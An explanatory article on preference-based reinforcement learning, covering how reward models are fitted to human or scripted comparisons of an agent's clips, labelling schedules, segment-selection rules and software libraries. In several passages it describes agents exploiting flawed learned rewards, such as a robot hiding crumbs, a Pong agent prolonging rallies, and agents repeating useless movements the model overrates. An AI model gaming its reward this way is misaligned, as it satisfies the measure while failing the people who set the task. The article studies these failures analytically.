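# Learning a reward function from rankings of an agent's own training behaviour

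## Background: training an agent when nobody can write down the reward

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods train a computer agent to do tasks that people can recognise when they see them done but cannot easily reduce to a formula. While the agent practises, a person, or a program standing in for one, watches short clips of its behaviour and judges which are better. A neural network learns to predict those judgements, and the agent learns to behave in ways that the network scores highly. Researchers developed these methods on simulated robots and video games, and chatbot companies now use a version of them to train language models.

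### Reinforcement learning with a walking robot

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a number that measures success. For example, it can be used to train the standard "walker" in Gymnasium, a public library of practice environments that the Farama Foundation maintains. The walker is a simulated two-legged robot with a torso on top, and it has to learn to walk in a two-dimensional world. According to the documentation of Gym, the library's predecessor, the agent receives 17 numbers at every time step, which describe the positions and speeds of the body parts. It then outputs six numbers between −1 and 1, which set the torques at the joints. The rule that turns the 17 numbers into the six is the *policy*. It is usually a neural network, and because training starts from random weights, the walker twitches and falls over at first.

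A complete run produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of observations and actions from start to finish. The Farama Foundation's documentation sets the limit for the walker at 1,000 steps, with an earlier end if the figure falls. A short piece of a trajectory, often a second or two long, is a *segment*. After each step the environment also gives the agent a *reward*. With the default settings, the walker's reward per step is

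forward speed + 1 (while the torso stays upright) − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques).

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run. Most algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. The learning algorithm runs the policy repeatedly and adjusts the network so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. The agent learns everything it knows about walking from the reward, since nobody tells it to bend a knee or swing a leg.

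The weights in the formula therefore matter a lot. Without discounting, a walker that stands still for a full run collects about 1,000, and one that walks at a metre per second collects nearly 2,000. The torque penalty can never exceed 0.006 per step, so it barely affects the total. If the designer had set its weight to 1 instead of 0.001, full effort at all six joints would subtract 6 per step, and the agent could easily score higher by standing still.

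### Why a reward is hard to write

Designers find such weights mostly by trying them out. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, a guide to environments built on the MuJoCo physics simulator, recommends that people adapting them to a new robot start with a torque weight of zero and raise it as needed. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, describe reward design in general as informal trial and error, in which practitioners adjust the function until the agent behaves acceptably. According to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), rewards for humanoid control have often had 20 or more terms, covering posture, joint positions and foot placement, which makes them hard to tune and the training brittle. The same work produced robust walking with fewer than ten terms, so some of that complexity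 was avoidable, but even a short reward function requires someone to express a good gait in numbers.

Walking is also an easier case than most, because speed and height are easy to measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the harder examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear which function would correspond to a clean table. A rough approximation can lead to *reward exploitation*, which is behaviour that scores highly on the reward as written but does the intended job badly. For example, a robot rewarded when no crumbs are visible might push them under a plate.

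Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, faced a different obstacle with swarms of small robots. The designer knows what the swarm should achieve together but not what any single robot should do to achieve it, and so can neither write a reward for an individual robot's behaviour nor demonstrate that behaviour.

### Judging clips instead

An agent can learn from a good demonstration where one exists. Imitation learning copies the demonstrator's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward under which the demonstrations look close to optimal, then trains an agent on that reward. Both methods need somebody who can perform the task. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) pointed out that a person who cannot steer a robot with many motors, or fly a simulated helicopter, may still be able to tell whether the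 machine did well. A demonstrator's body also differs from the robot's. Akrour and colleagues noted that clips of the agent's own behaviour avoid this mismatch because they show only movements the robot can make.

The person could score each clip or say which of two clips is better. To score a walker's clips out of 10, a person has to keep the scale steady over hundreds of clips while the walker progresses from falling over to walking. Knox and Stone suspected, but did not test, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so that the same behaviour earns less approval later. Comparisons need no scale, and Christiano and colleagues chose them because they found it much easier for people to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

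Kharyal and colleagues object to comparisons because each one conveys a single bit of information and doesn't let the person say that both clips are bad. They also cite a 2024 study by White and colleagues in which people found rating single clips less effort than comparing pairs.

Whichever form the judgements take, people can't judge everything an agent does, because deep reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Researchers therefore train a *reward model*, a network that takes in an observation and an action and outputs a number. They fit it so that its outputs add up to a higher total over the segments people preferred. The model can then score every step of every run, including the great majority that no person has watched, and the agent trains on these scores as if they were an ordinary reward. As the agent changes, people label new clips and the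 researchers refit the model.

### Online and offline feedback

Feedback is *online* if people label the agent's recent behaviour throughout training, and *offline* if they supply a fixed set of labels beforehand. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, the best-known offline relative of the method. T-REX starts from a set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best and fits a reward model so that, of any two demonstrations, the higher-ranked one receives the larger total reward. An agent then trains on the finished model with no further human input.

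Rankings add information that demonstrations alone lack. A reward of zero everywhere makes any set of demonstrations optimal, but a single ranked pair rules it out. Because the reward model is fitted to account for why some demonstrations are better than others, it can also assign higher reward to behaviour better than any of them. To test this on simulated robots, Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward and saved 100 snapshots of its policy during training. They recorded one trajectory from each snapshot and kept only poor ones, such as the worst 9, 12 or 18 for a hopping robot. They then fitted the reward model to 5,000 random pairs of 50-step pieces from these trajectories. Across robot tasks and Atari games, agents trained on such models often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

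T-REX can therefore learn from an agent's training history, but that history comes from a different agent and is fixed before the new agent starts training. The new agent may reach states that appear nowhere in the ranked set, and nobody corrects the reward model when it does. This can lead to bad behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the beginning of training, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies. Their labels covered only early play, whereas the T-REX demonstrations spanned a range of skill, which may partly explain why the results differed. Brown and colleagues object that online feedback requires thousands of labels and constant human supervision while the agent trains.

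### From key presses to deep networks

Knox and Stone's system, TAMER, used direct human scores. A person watched an agent play Tetris, or drive an underpowered car out of a valley (the "mountain car" problem), and pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove. TAMER fitted a model to the key presses and chose the action with the highest predicted approval. It did not add up future approval, as a return adds up future reward, because Knox and Stone assumed that an attentive trainer already takes an action's long-term effects into account. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to label single actions, so the program spread the credit for each key press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. The Tetris agents learned quickly, clearing about 66 lines by their third game, when the other methods in the comparison cleared five at most. But they also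 stopped improving early, while the best of the other methods reached hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

Akrour and colleagues replaced approval of single actions with rankings of whole runs. Their robot performed a policy, and an expert ranked the performance against earlier ones. An algorithm estimated the return from these rankings, and an evolutionary search used the estimate to find the next policy to perform. To make the estimate, the program grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters, described each run by the share of time it spent in each cluster, and learned one weight per cluster. In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal after 39 performances on average, compared with 140 when the search relied on the expert's preferences alone.

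A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) added a rule for choosing the demonstration whose ranking was expected to be most useful. On the mountain car and a model of cancer drug dosing, the method matched inverse reinforcement learning after 15 rankings. Inverse reinforcement learning reached that level sooner, in seven rounds on the mountain car and two on drug dosing, but it started with an expert's demonstration.

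Ranking whole runs takes a lot of the expert's time. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) instead showed the expert two snippets at a time, usually 10 or 20 steps long, which started from the same state. They tried this on four textbook control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart and keeping a bicycle upright. Their algorithm inferred the expert's policy directly, without a reward model, and needed a simulator that they could reset to any state. In their experiments, as in those of Akrour's group, the expert was a program.

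Christiano and colleagues combined the repeated cycle of Akrour's group with the short clips of Wilson's, dropped the shared starting state, and used deep networks for both the policy and the reward model. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm compared most of the clips, each one to two seconds long. On simulated robots, the agents performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Researchers then applied the approach to language models, where people compare two answers instead of two clips. It became widely known as reinforcement learning from human feedback through systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT.

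### Testing on tasks with a known reward

Although the method is meant for tasks without a measure of success, most of these experiments used tasks that already had one, so that researchers could measure how well the method worked. They can hide this *true reward* from the agent, train on labels alone, and then use the true reward to score the result. They can also train a second agent on the true reward and compare the two. When Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, no reward function existed for the task, so they could only show videos and let people judge.

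The hidden reward can produce the labels as well. In the definition that Christiano and colleagues use, a reward function r generates a set of preferences if segment 1 wins over segment 2 whenever

r(o¹₀, a¹₀) + … + r(o¹ₖ₋₁, a¹ₖ₋₁) > r(o²₀, a²₀) + … + r(o²ₖ₋₁, a²ₖ₋₁),

where o and a are the observations and actions at each of the k steps. A *scripted teacher* is a program that applies such a rule. It is cheap and it makes experiments repeatable, which is why Akrour and colleagues used one. The practice continues: *PRIMT* (2025) includes, as an upper bound, an oracle that compares trajectories by their total true reward. A script of this kind makes no mistakes, and its labels fit a reward function exactly. People's labels need not, so success with a scripted teacher leaves open how the method fares with people.

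Even when the reward is hidden, the environment can reveal part of the task. In a standard walking task, a run ends when the figure falls. If the reward model's outputs are positive, the agent collects more reward in longer runs, so it learns to stay upright even without any labels about falling. Christiano and colleagues modified their robot tasks to remove such hints.

With these precautions, researchers can ask three separate questions. The first is how good the final behaviour is, which they measure by comparing the finished policy's true return with that of an agent trained on the true reward. The second is how quickly and steadily training gets there, which they measure by counting practice steps and labels and checking whether some runs collapse or fall far behind others. The third is whether the learned reward is right, so that a different agent could safely train on it.

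A walker may learn to walk well even if its final reward model is sound only along the path it took through training. The agent trained on a series of models, each refitted to labels of its latest behaviour. A newly initialised agent may pass through states that the first agent never visited, where no label has constrained the final model. Akrour and colleagues remarked that their weights could rise and fall during training, so a state might count as highly beneficial early on and lose that value later. In 2012, they treated an accurate estimate of the return as only a means to a competent policy.

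Researchers also have not settled what "right" should mean for a reward function. Adding the same constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, does not change any comparison between segments of equal length, so the labels cannot determine the exact reward values. Kharyal and colleagues note that the literature has no well-defined way to evaluate a reward function. In practice, researchers can check whether the reward model ranks unfamiliar behaviour in the same order as the true reward, or freeze the model and train a new agent on it.

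## The training loop step by step

Neither the policy nor the reward model can finish training before the other starts, so researchers alternate between them in a loop.

### The basic procedure

The run begins with a policy and a reward model that both have random weights. It then cycles through five steps:

1. Act. The agent runs its current policy in the environment, and the program stores the trajectories without any rewards.
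2. Pick segments. The program cuts short segments out of recent trajectories and puts them in pairs, either at random or by a rule that favours informative pairs.
3. Label. A person or a scripted teacher marks one segment of each pair as better, or both as equal, and the program adds the answer to its stored labels. If the labeller can't compare the two, the program drops the pair.
4. Refit. The program trains the reward model further on the stored labels.
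5. Train on. The agent practises for a while with the refitted model supplying the reward, and the cycle returns to step 1.

If the loop uses rankings instead of comparisons, the program shows larger groups of segments, and if it uses ratings, the program shows one segment at a time. The rest of the loop stays the same. Published descriptions divide the loop slightly differently. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), for example, lists four phases because it treats picking and labelling as one. In most implementations, steps 5 and 1 overlap because the agent produces new trajectories while it trains.

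### Running the steps at the same time

Christiano and colleagues did not make the steps wait for each other. Their system ran three processes side by side, each of which passed its results to the next:

| Process | Takes in | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Policy training | The latest reward model | Trajectories |
| Comparison by a person or script | Pairs of segments from those trajectories | Labelled pairs |
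| Reward model fitting | All the labelled pairs it has kept | An updated reward model |

On the Atari games, the fitting process looped continuously over the stored labels, processing about one label for every ten steps the agent took. It kept only the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones would still influence the fit once the total had grown large. The contractors signed up for time slots and opened a web page that showed them one pair of clips after another, spending three to five seconds on each pair. When the server occasionally ran out of clips, they were instructed to wait a minute and refresh the page.

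This arrangement wastes no time, but it makes the quality of the reward model depend on when the labellers work. The agent keeps training when nobody is labelling, and a burst of labels afterwards covers only what the agent is doing at that time. Christiano and colleagues attributed the irregular progress of their hopping robot to one contractor deviating from the labelling schedule. They also suggested that uneven labelling might partly explain why human labels often did slightly worse than scripted ones on Atari, because the labels could be concentrated in a narrow range of situations.

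### Fixed rounds: one full run in numbers

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran the same steps in a fixed order, training agents on nine Atari games with the score hidden. In each round, the agent played 100,000 steps against a reward model that did not change. The program then drew clips at random from that round's play, the teacher labelled them, and the program refitted the model before the next round began. A full run had 500 rounds, or 50 million steps, which is more than 900 hours of play at 15 steps per second.

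Each clip lasted 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds. The full label budget was 6,800 pairs of clips, and the teacher labelled 500 of them before the first round. In the main version of the experiment, the agent had already learned to imitate a human expert's games, so the first clips showed some competent play. The program trained the reward model on those 500 labels for 50,000 batches. The agent then trained on the expert's games again, now with rewards from the model, and the first round began.

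The remaining 6,300 labels arrived at a falling rate, roughly proportional to

5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000),

where T is the number of steps the agent has taken so far. The rate is therefore half its initial value after 5 million steps and one eleventh of it at the end. Spreading 6,300 labels over 500 rounds in this way gives approximately these numbers:

| Steps taken | Pairs labelled per round | Labels so far |
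|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 500 |
| 5 million | 26 | 2,300 |
| 10 million | 17 | 3,400 |
| 25 million | 9 | 5,200 |
| 50 million | 5 | 6,800 |

Half of all the labels arrived in the first fifth of the run. After each round, however many new labels there were, Ibarz and colleagues trained the reward model on 6,250 batches of 16 pairs drawn at random from all the labels collected so far. This made 100,000 draws per round, or one for each step the agent took, which is about ten times the rate in Christiano's system. They also kept every label instead of discarding the oldest.

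Very little of the agent's experience ever reaches the teacher. A pair contains two clips of 25 steps, so 6,800 pairs cover

6,800 × 2 × 25 = 340,000 steps,

which is about 0.7 per cent of 50 million. This is an upper limit, because clips drawn at random can overlap. Coverage also shrinks during the run. The teacher sees about 2.6 per cent of the play in the first round and about 0.25 per cent in the last.

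In most of these experiments, a scripted teacher labelled clips immediately. When people did the labelling, they worked through a batch about every six hours. The agent completed around 12 rounds in that time, so some of the clips they judged were more than a million steps old. A full run takes about ten days at that pace, but the labelling itself takes only about nine hours at the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed.

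Unlike simultaneous processes, fixed rounds give the agent a constant reward within each round. They also keep the number of labels at each stage independent of how fast anybody works, so another researcher can repeat the run. However, the reward model lags behind the agent by up to a round, or by 12 rounds with human labels. Alternating updates remain in use. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that switches between updating the reward model and training the policy, and requests labels until it has used up its label budget.

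### Labels before training starts

An untrained reward model outputs arbitrary numbers, and an agent that trains on them will learn an arbitrary habit. That habit can be hard to undo, because if the agent always does the same thing, its clips look alike and the labeller has little to compare. Christiano and colleagues therefore collected a first batch of labels on a random policy's behaviour before the agent started learning. On the simulated robots, this batch was 175 of the 700 labels. On Atari, it was 500 of the 5,500, and they trained the reward model on this batch for 200 passes to reduce the risk that the agent would irreversibly learn a bad policy.

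Random behaviour is a poor source of first clips if an agent is unlikely to make progress on the task by chance. In the games Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, a randomly acting agent rarely scores any points, so in most pairs nothing good happens in either clip, and the scripted teacher marks them as equal. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents made no progress on either game from comparisons alone. A high share of ties in the first batch is an early sign that the agent may not start to learn. However, Christiano and colleagues reported that ties, which never made up a large majority of their labels, still gave the reward model useful information.

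Researchers have two main ways to get better first clips. One is to start from demonstrations, as Ibarz and colleagues did. Even a fifth of their demonstrations, typically a single playthrough, significantly improved performance on the games that needed them. The other, which needs no expert, is to train the agent first without labels, on a reward for reaching varied states, as in the system that *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* describes. The teacher starts labelling only after that, so the clips show a wider range of behaviour than a random policy would produce.

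### How often to ask afterwards

The simplest schedule requests the same number of labels at regular intervals. *SENIOR* (2025), a method for training robot arms and similar machines, requests M comparisons every K iterations. A small K keeps the reward model up to date but interrupts the labeller often. A large K lets the labeller work in longer sessions, but the agent trains for longer on a reward model that may no longer suit its behaviour.

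Christiano's and Ibarz's groups instead asked for labels less often as training went on. Christiano and colleagues wanted a good reward model from the start, because everything the agent learns depends on it, but also needed to save some labels for situations the agent would reach only later. Kharyal and colleagues, whose rating-based method is called R4, also ask for labels more often early on and give two further reasons. Early labels reduce the influence of the reward model's random starting weights, and longer gaps later give the agent time to adapt to each new version of the model, so that the next labels describe behaviour the new version has shaped.

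Collecting labels early also has a drawback, because labels from the first rounds mostly compare bad behaviour with slightly less bad behaviour. They can teach a walker's reward model that staying upright is better than falling, but not how a shuffle differs from a good stride. Each label used early leaves one fewer for later rounds, when such differences start to matter.

The experiments so far don't settle the question. Christiano's group tested the effect of removing six parts of their system, but the falling rate was not one of them. Ibarz's group varied only the total number of labels and kept the shape of the schedule. Kharyal and colleagues tried their front-loaded schedule on four rival methods: PEBBLE, SURF and QPA, which learn from comparisons, and an earlier method that learns from ratings. The rivals performed about the same as they had with evenly spaced labels, or worse, so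 the published comparison uses even spacing for them.

R4 gained only a little from the schedule. Kharyal and colleagues removed both the schedule and R4's rule for choosing segments in three tasks. In two of them, R4 did about as well without them, and using both together brought small improvements. The rival methods otherwise ran with their default settings, which may suit regular labelling better. R4 may also benefit more from early labels because its scripted teacher starts with a finer scale. On one walking task, the teacher sorted returns below 100 into eight classes for the first 40 labels and into three after that.

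On this evidence, even spacing is a reasonable default, and a front-loaded schedule is an option to test on each method. If a similar task with a known reward exists, a scripted teacher can replace human labelling in the test.

A larger label budget does not guarantee a better agent either. Ibarz and colleagues repeated their runs with a half, a quarter and a sixth of the labels. Without demonstrations, doubling the labels from 3,400 to 6,800 lowered their agents' scores from about 4,000 to 3,000 on Beamrider and from 7,800 to 5,800 on Q\*bert. Each figure comes from at most three runs, so chance may account for some of the difference. On Breakout, the larger budget raised the score from 40 to 100.

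### Why labels must keep arriving

The extreme form of front-loading is to collect every label before training begins. Christiano and colleagues tested this with a scripted teacher on the robots and the Atari games, and the agents performed poorly. The Atari agents started with 5,000 labels, nearly as many as the 5,500 the standard version received over the whole run, so a shortage of labels cannot be the main reason they did poorly.

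This experiment produced the Pong agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. Pong is a simple form of table tennis in which each side moves a paddle up and down and scores when the ball gets past the other's paddle. An untrained agent misses most balls and almost never scores, so the early clips show many lost points and hardly any won. A reward model can fit the labels on these clips very well just by giving a low reward for a missed ball. An agent trained on this model learns to return every ball, which earns all the reward the model offers. In some runs, the two sides repeated the same sequence of shots endlessly.

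By then the agent's play looked nothing like the clips the teacher had labelled. The teacher could have corrected the reward model by comparing an endless rally with one the agent won, but the labelling was over. Christiano and colleagues attribute poor results like these to the change in the situations an agent meets as it learns. They argue that a model fitted to early behaviour captures only part of the true reward, and that the agent then pursues only that part. When the labels were spread over training, 3,300 were enough for the Pong agent to match or nearly match one trained on the real score.

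Later labels also correct mistakes that the agent has found in the reward model. If the model wrongly gives a high reward for some useless movement, the agent learns to repeat it, and the movement starts to appear in the clips. The teacher marks those clips as worse, and the next refit lowers the reward. Ibarz and colleagues saw traces of this process in their runs, especially with noisy labels. The predicted reward rose while the game score temporarily fell. They found lasting exploitation only after labelling had stopped. On a task without a known score, the predicted reward is the only number available, so its rise would look like progress unless somebody watched the clips.

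The speed of correction depends on the labelling schedule. In the last rounds of Ibarz's full run, the teacher sees about ten clips per round. A behaviour that fills one clip in 20 has roughly a 40 per cent chance of appearing among them, so several rounds may pass before anybody labels it. Even then, one or two labels among 6,800 may not change the model much. A steeply falling schedule leaves few labels for the end of a run, when the agent is best at finding the model's errors, so it is sensible to keep some of the budget for the late rounds.

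### Software

imitation, a Python library from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, implements the loop with fixed rounds. The user chooses the total number of agent steps, the total number of comparisons and the number of rounds. In each round the program gathers labels, refits the reward model and trains the agent, in that order. By default it spends 10 per cent of the comparisons on a randomly initialised agent before training starts, and it fits the reward model to them for 200 times as many passes as in later rounds. It also stops with an error if runs differ in length, to keep early endings from giving hints about the task.

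The code's default schedule, "hyperbolic", sets the labelling rate proportional to 1/(1 + t), where t is the fraction of training completed. Since t never exceeds 1, the rate falls only to half its starting value, while in Ibarz's runs it fell to an eleventh. A user who wants Ibarz's schedule has to supply the function 1/(1 + 10t). The code also trains the agent once after the initial batch of labels and again after every later round, so a run set to five rounds contains six periods of training. The agent therefore gets 20 per cent more training than the user asked for, which matters when comparing it with an agent trained on the true reward.

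The imitation library is usable, but its development has almost stopped. Its first stable version came out in October 2023 (*Release Notes*, 2023). Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed version 1.0.1 from January 2025 as the latest at the end of August 2025. Its *imitation* page shows 95 open issues and a single commit in a year, although people were still downloading the package nearly 4,000 times a month.

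*B-Pref* (2021) is a benchmark for comparing methods of this kind, with published code for its experiments. The code runs two versions of the loop, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, which train the agent with different algorithms. The user sets the label budget and picks one of six scripted teachers, including one that never errs and one that gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. This is research code for reproducing the paper's results, and it is now dated. The instructions still list the full settings for one group of robot tasks as coming soon. They also install the newest version of the software for those tasks, which may differ from the version used for the published results.

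Both packages include only scripted teachers. To train an agent on human judgements, users have to build an interface that shows people the clips and records their answers.

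## Choosing which of the agent's trajectories to label

People can label only a small part of what an agent does, so the choice of clips matters. Researchers try to get varied behaviour from the agent before collecting the first labels, then use a rule to pick which clips to label.

### Getting useful first clips

One way to get more varied clips is to have the agent explore before anybody labels anything. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, reward the agent in this phase for raising the entropy of the states it visits,

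H(s) = −E[log p(s)],

which is high if the agent spreads its time over many states and low if it keeps returning to a few. The probability p(s) is too hard to compute for most robots, so Lee and colleagues use distances instead. A state in a rarely visited region lies far from its neighbours, and the reward for it is

r(sₜ) = log ‖sₜ − sₜᵏ‖,

where sₜᵏ is the k-th nearest state in the replay buffer, the store of the agent's past experience. The phase repeats four steps:

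1. The agent acts, and the program stores the new state.
2. The program measures the distance from this state to all stored states and takes the logarithm of the k-th smallest.
3. It divides the result by a running estimate of the standard deviation, which keeps the rewards on a steady scale.
4. The learning algorithm updates the policy on these rewards as it would on any others.

A walker that has only lain on the floor earns more for sitting up, because no stored state resembles that posture. The phase lasts 10,000 steps, or about ten full runs. Lee and colleagues tested it on a four-legged robot, Quadruped, with 1,400 comparisons, and found that it sped up learning and raised the final return. Adding it to their own version of Christiano's method also improved results on Quadruped and the walker. However, the distance formula counts every difference between states, so an agent can spend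 the phase on movements unrelated to the task.

Exploration of this kind may not be enough in a game where points require a long sequence of correct moves. Ibarz and colleagues therefore started from an expert's recorded games. Before the first labels, the agent trained on these recordings to value the expert's action above all others by a set margin. It trained on them again after the reward model was first fitted, because part of its learning rule needs rewards. The program could also pair each of the first clips with a random clip of the expert and label the expert's as better. The 500 initial pairs contain 1,000 clips, so this option added 1,000 labels without any work by the teacher.

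Demonstrations helped greatly in four of the nine games: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. On Q\*bert, agents did better with demonstrations and 1,100 labels than with 6,800 labels alone. Demonstrations made no significant difference in most of the other games, and they hurt performance in the driving game Enduro, which Ibarz and colleagues attributed to the expert's relatively poor play. The automatic labels mattered most in Private Eye, where agents trained on comparisons did much worse than agents that only imitated the expert, unless the program added these labels. However, the labels are crude because they favour the expert even in clips where the expert does nothing useful.

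*Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2025) introduces SDP, a method that runs a random policy for 50,000 steps and labels every step with the lowest reward possible in the task, such as zero. It fits the reward model to these rewards and puts the same steps in the agent's replay buffer. The agent then practises briefly, which changes its behaviour, and the labeller's first clips come from this practice. The labeller therefore doesn't need to teach the reward model that random behaviour is bad.

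Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four existing methods on nine simulated robot tasks. It significantly improved learning speed or final performance in 23 of the 36 combinations and never made either significantly worse. In a further study, 16 people trained agents to swing up a pendulum, using 40 comparisons, or a pole on a cart, using 48. SDP significantly outperformed PEBBLE on both tasks, in learning speed or final performance. In a test on the walker that used numerical scores instead of comparisons, leaving out either the reward model's early training or the agent's early practice made the results worse.

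SDP relies on random behaviour being close to the worst possible. This holds for a walker that falls over at once, but it would not hold for balancing a pole that starts upright, because a random policy does well for the first few moments. The user also has to know the lowest reward, but a task without a written reward function does not specify one. Any low number might do if it suits the scale of the rewards that the model later learns from comparisons.

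A user who already has labels for similar tasks can reuse them. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fits a reward model to labelled clips from related tasks and uses it as the starting point for a new task. It then matches pairs of clips from the new task to labelled pairs from the old ones and copies the labels across, so nobody has to label clips from the new task.

### Rules for picking segments

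Once the agent produces varied behaviour, the program has to choose from thousands of possible pairs. Several of the rules depend on an ensemble, which is a set of reward models fitted separately to the labels. Christiano's and Lee's groups both used three. Model m adds up its predicted rewards over each segment to get R₁ and R₂, and converts them into a probability that the labeller will prefer segment 1:

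pₘ = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If the two totals are equal, the probability is 0.5. With p̄ as the average over the M models, the main rules are:

- Uniform sampling draws pairs at random.
- Disagreement sampling keeps the pairs with the highest variance between models, (1/M) Σ (pₘ − p̄)². Christiano and colleagues drew ten candidate pairs for each one they showed to the labeller.
- Entropy sampling keeps the pairs with the highest value of −p̄ ln p̄ − (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄). This peaks at p̄ = 0.5, where the answer is hardest to predict.
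- Policy-aligned sampling draws pairs only from the agent's most recent trajectories. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it as part of their method QPA.
- Stratified sampling, which Kharyal and colleagues use in R4, sorts the latest 50 trajectories by predicted return. It takes a third of the sample from the top 30 per cent and the rest from the remaining 70 per cent. From each trajectory it cuts either a random segment or the one with the highest predicted return, with equal probability.
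- Optimistic sampling keeps the pairs with the highest sum of p̄ and the standard deviation of the pₘ. It comes from Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*.

The names of these selection methods are not entirely standard. *SENIOR* uses "entropy-based" selection to mean choosing segments whose states lie far from their neighbours, which is closer to Lee's exploration reward than to Lee's sampling rule.

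To see how the rules differ, suppose three reward models have rated two pairs of walker clips and there is time to label only one pair. Pair A shows a long stride and a fast shuffle, while pair B shows two nearly identical strides.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that segment 1 wins, by model | 0.90, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Variance (disagreement) | 0.127 | 0.002 |
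| Entropy of the average | 0.673 | 0.693 |
| Average plus standard deviation (optimistic) | 0.96 | 0.54 |

Disagreement sampling picks pair A. Two models predict that the stride will win and one predicts that the shuffle will, so a clear answer will contradict at least one of them. Entropy sampling picks pair B, although all three models already predict that it is close to a tie and a label would change them very little. Averaging the entropies of the individual models widens the gap, to 0.38 for pair A and 0.69 for pair B. A person would also find pair B harder to judge, so many ties and skipped pairs among the labels are a sign that an entropy rule is wasting labels. The rule makes more sense early in training, because a probability near 0.5 may also mean that the models have learned nothing about either clip.

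Optimistic sampling also picks pair A. Nabail and colleagues intend its formula to favour segments with high predicted reward and high uncertainty, but p̄ measures only how likely segment 1 is to beat segment 2. If all three models gave a pair a probability of 0.99, it would score 0.99 and be chosen over pair A, even though its label would give the models almost no new information. The score also depends on the order of the segments, so swapping the two in pair A lowers it from 0.96 to 0.76.

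R4's stratified rule favours the top trajectories only slightly. The top 30 per cent supply a third of the sample, so each is about 17 per cent more likely to appear than one from the rest. The choice of segment within a trajectory favours high predicted returns more strongly. Overall, the rule is fairly close to uniform sampling from recent behaviour, which may be why R4 performed about as well when Kharyal and colleagues removed the rule but kept the front-loaded schedule.

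### Conflicting results

Experiments comparing these rules give mixed results on whether choosing uncertain pairs helps. When Christiano and colleagues replaced disagreement sampling with random sampling, performance improved on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found that disagreement sampling was no better than uniform sampling and slowed reward model updates, so they used uniform sampling throughout.

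Lee and colleagues had more success. Disagreement and entropy sampling both beat uniform sampling on Quadruped, but neither helped on the walker or on Cheetah, a simulated running robot. With robot arms, the choice of rule made little difference on simple tasks such as closing a drawer or opening a window, but the uncertainty rules generally did better on the other four tasks, which included opening a door. Nabail and colleagues also tested entropy sampling on opening a door, with a different learning algorithm, and it averaged only 0.1 per cent success.

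Hu and colleagues attribute the weak results to what they call query-policy misalignment. PEBBLE normally picks pairs from a large store of past experience, so a pair may be informative about behaviour the agent has already abandoned. They illustrated this with a point that moves around a 10 × 10 square and must reach a goal as quickly as possible. Uniform and disagreement sampling both typically selected segments outside the areas the current policy visited. Picking from recent trajectories kept the labels close to the agent's current path, and the agent learned faster. On simulated walking and running tasks, performance fell when they drew 20 or 50 per cent of the pairs from the whole store instead.

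This cannot be the whole explanation, because Ibarz and colleagues drew their clips from the round of play that had just finished, and disagreement sampling still did not help. Christiano and colleagues also took clips from the current training process. Poor estimates of uncertainty are a likelier cause in these two experiments. Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation. Three models fitted to largely the same labels can make the same mistake, and then their predictions vary little where a label is most needed. The variance can also be high for strange clips that have little to do with the task.

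The benefit of choosing pairs carefully probably also depends on how difficult the task is. If a few hundred comparisons of random pairs are enough to teach the walker to walk, choosing better pairs can't help much. A four-legged robot has more joints to coordinate and more ways to move badly, so random pairs are more likely to miss the differences that matter.

Later results for QPA also suggest that no rule is best on every task. In runs by Kharyal and colleagues, QPA reached an average final return of 627 on the walker, against 246 for PEBBLE with uncertainty sampling, but 59 on Quadruped, against 107 for PEBBLE. Choosing recent clips thus seemed to help on the walker, where Lee's uncertainty rules had not, and to do worse on Quadruped, where those rules had helped. But each average comes from five runs that varied widely, and QPA also changes which experience the agent learns from, so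 the selection rule may not account for the difference.

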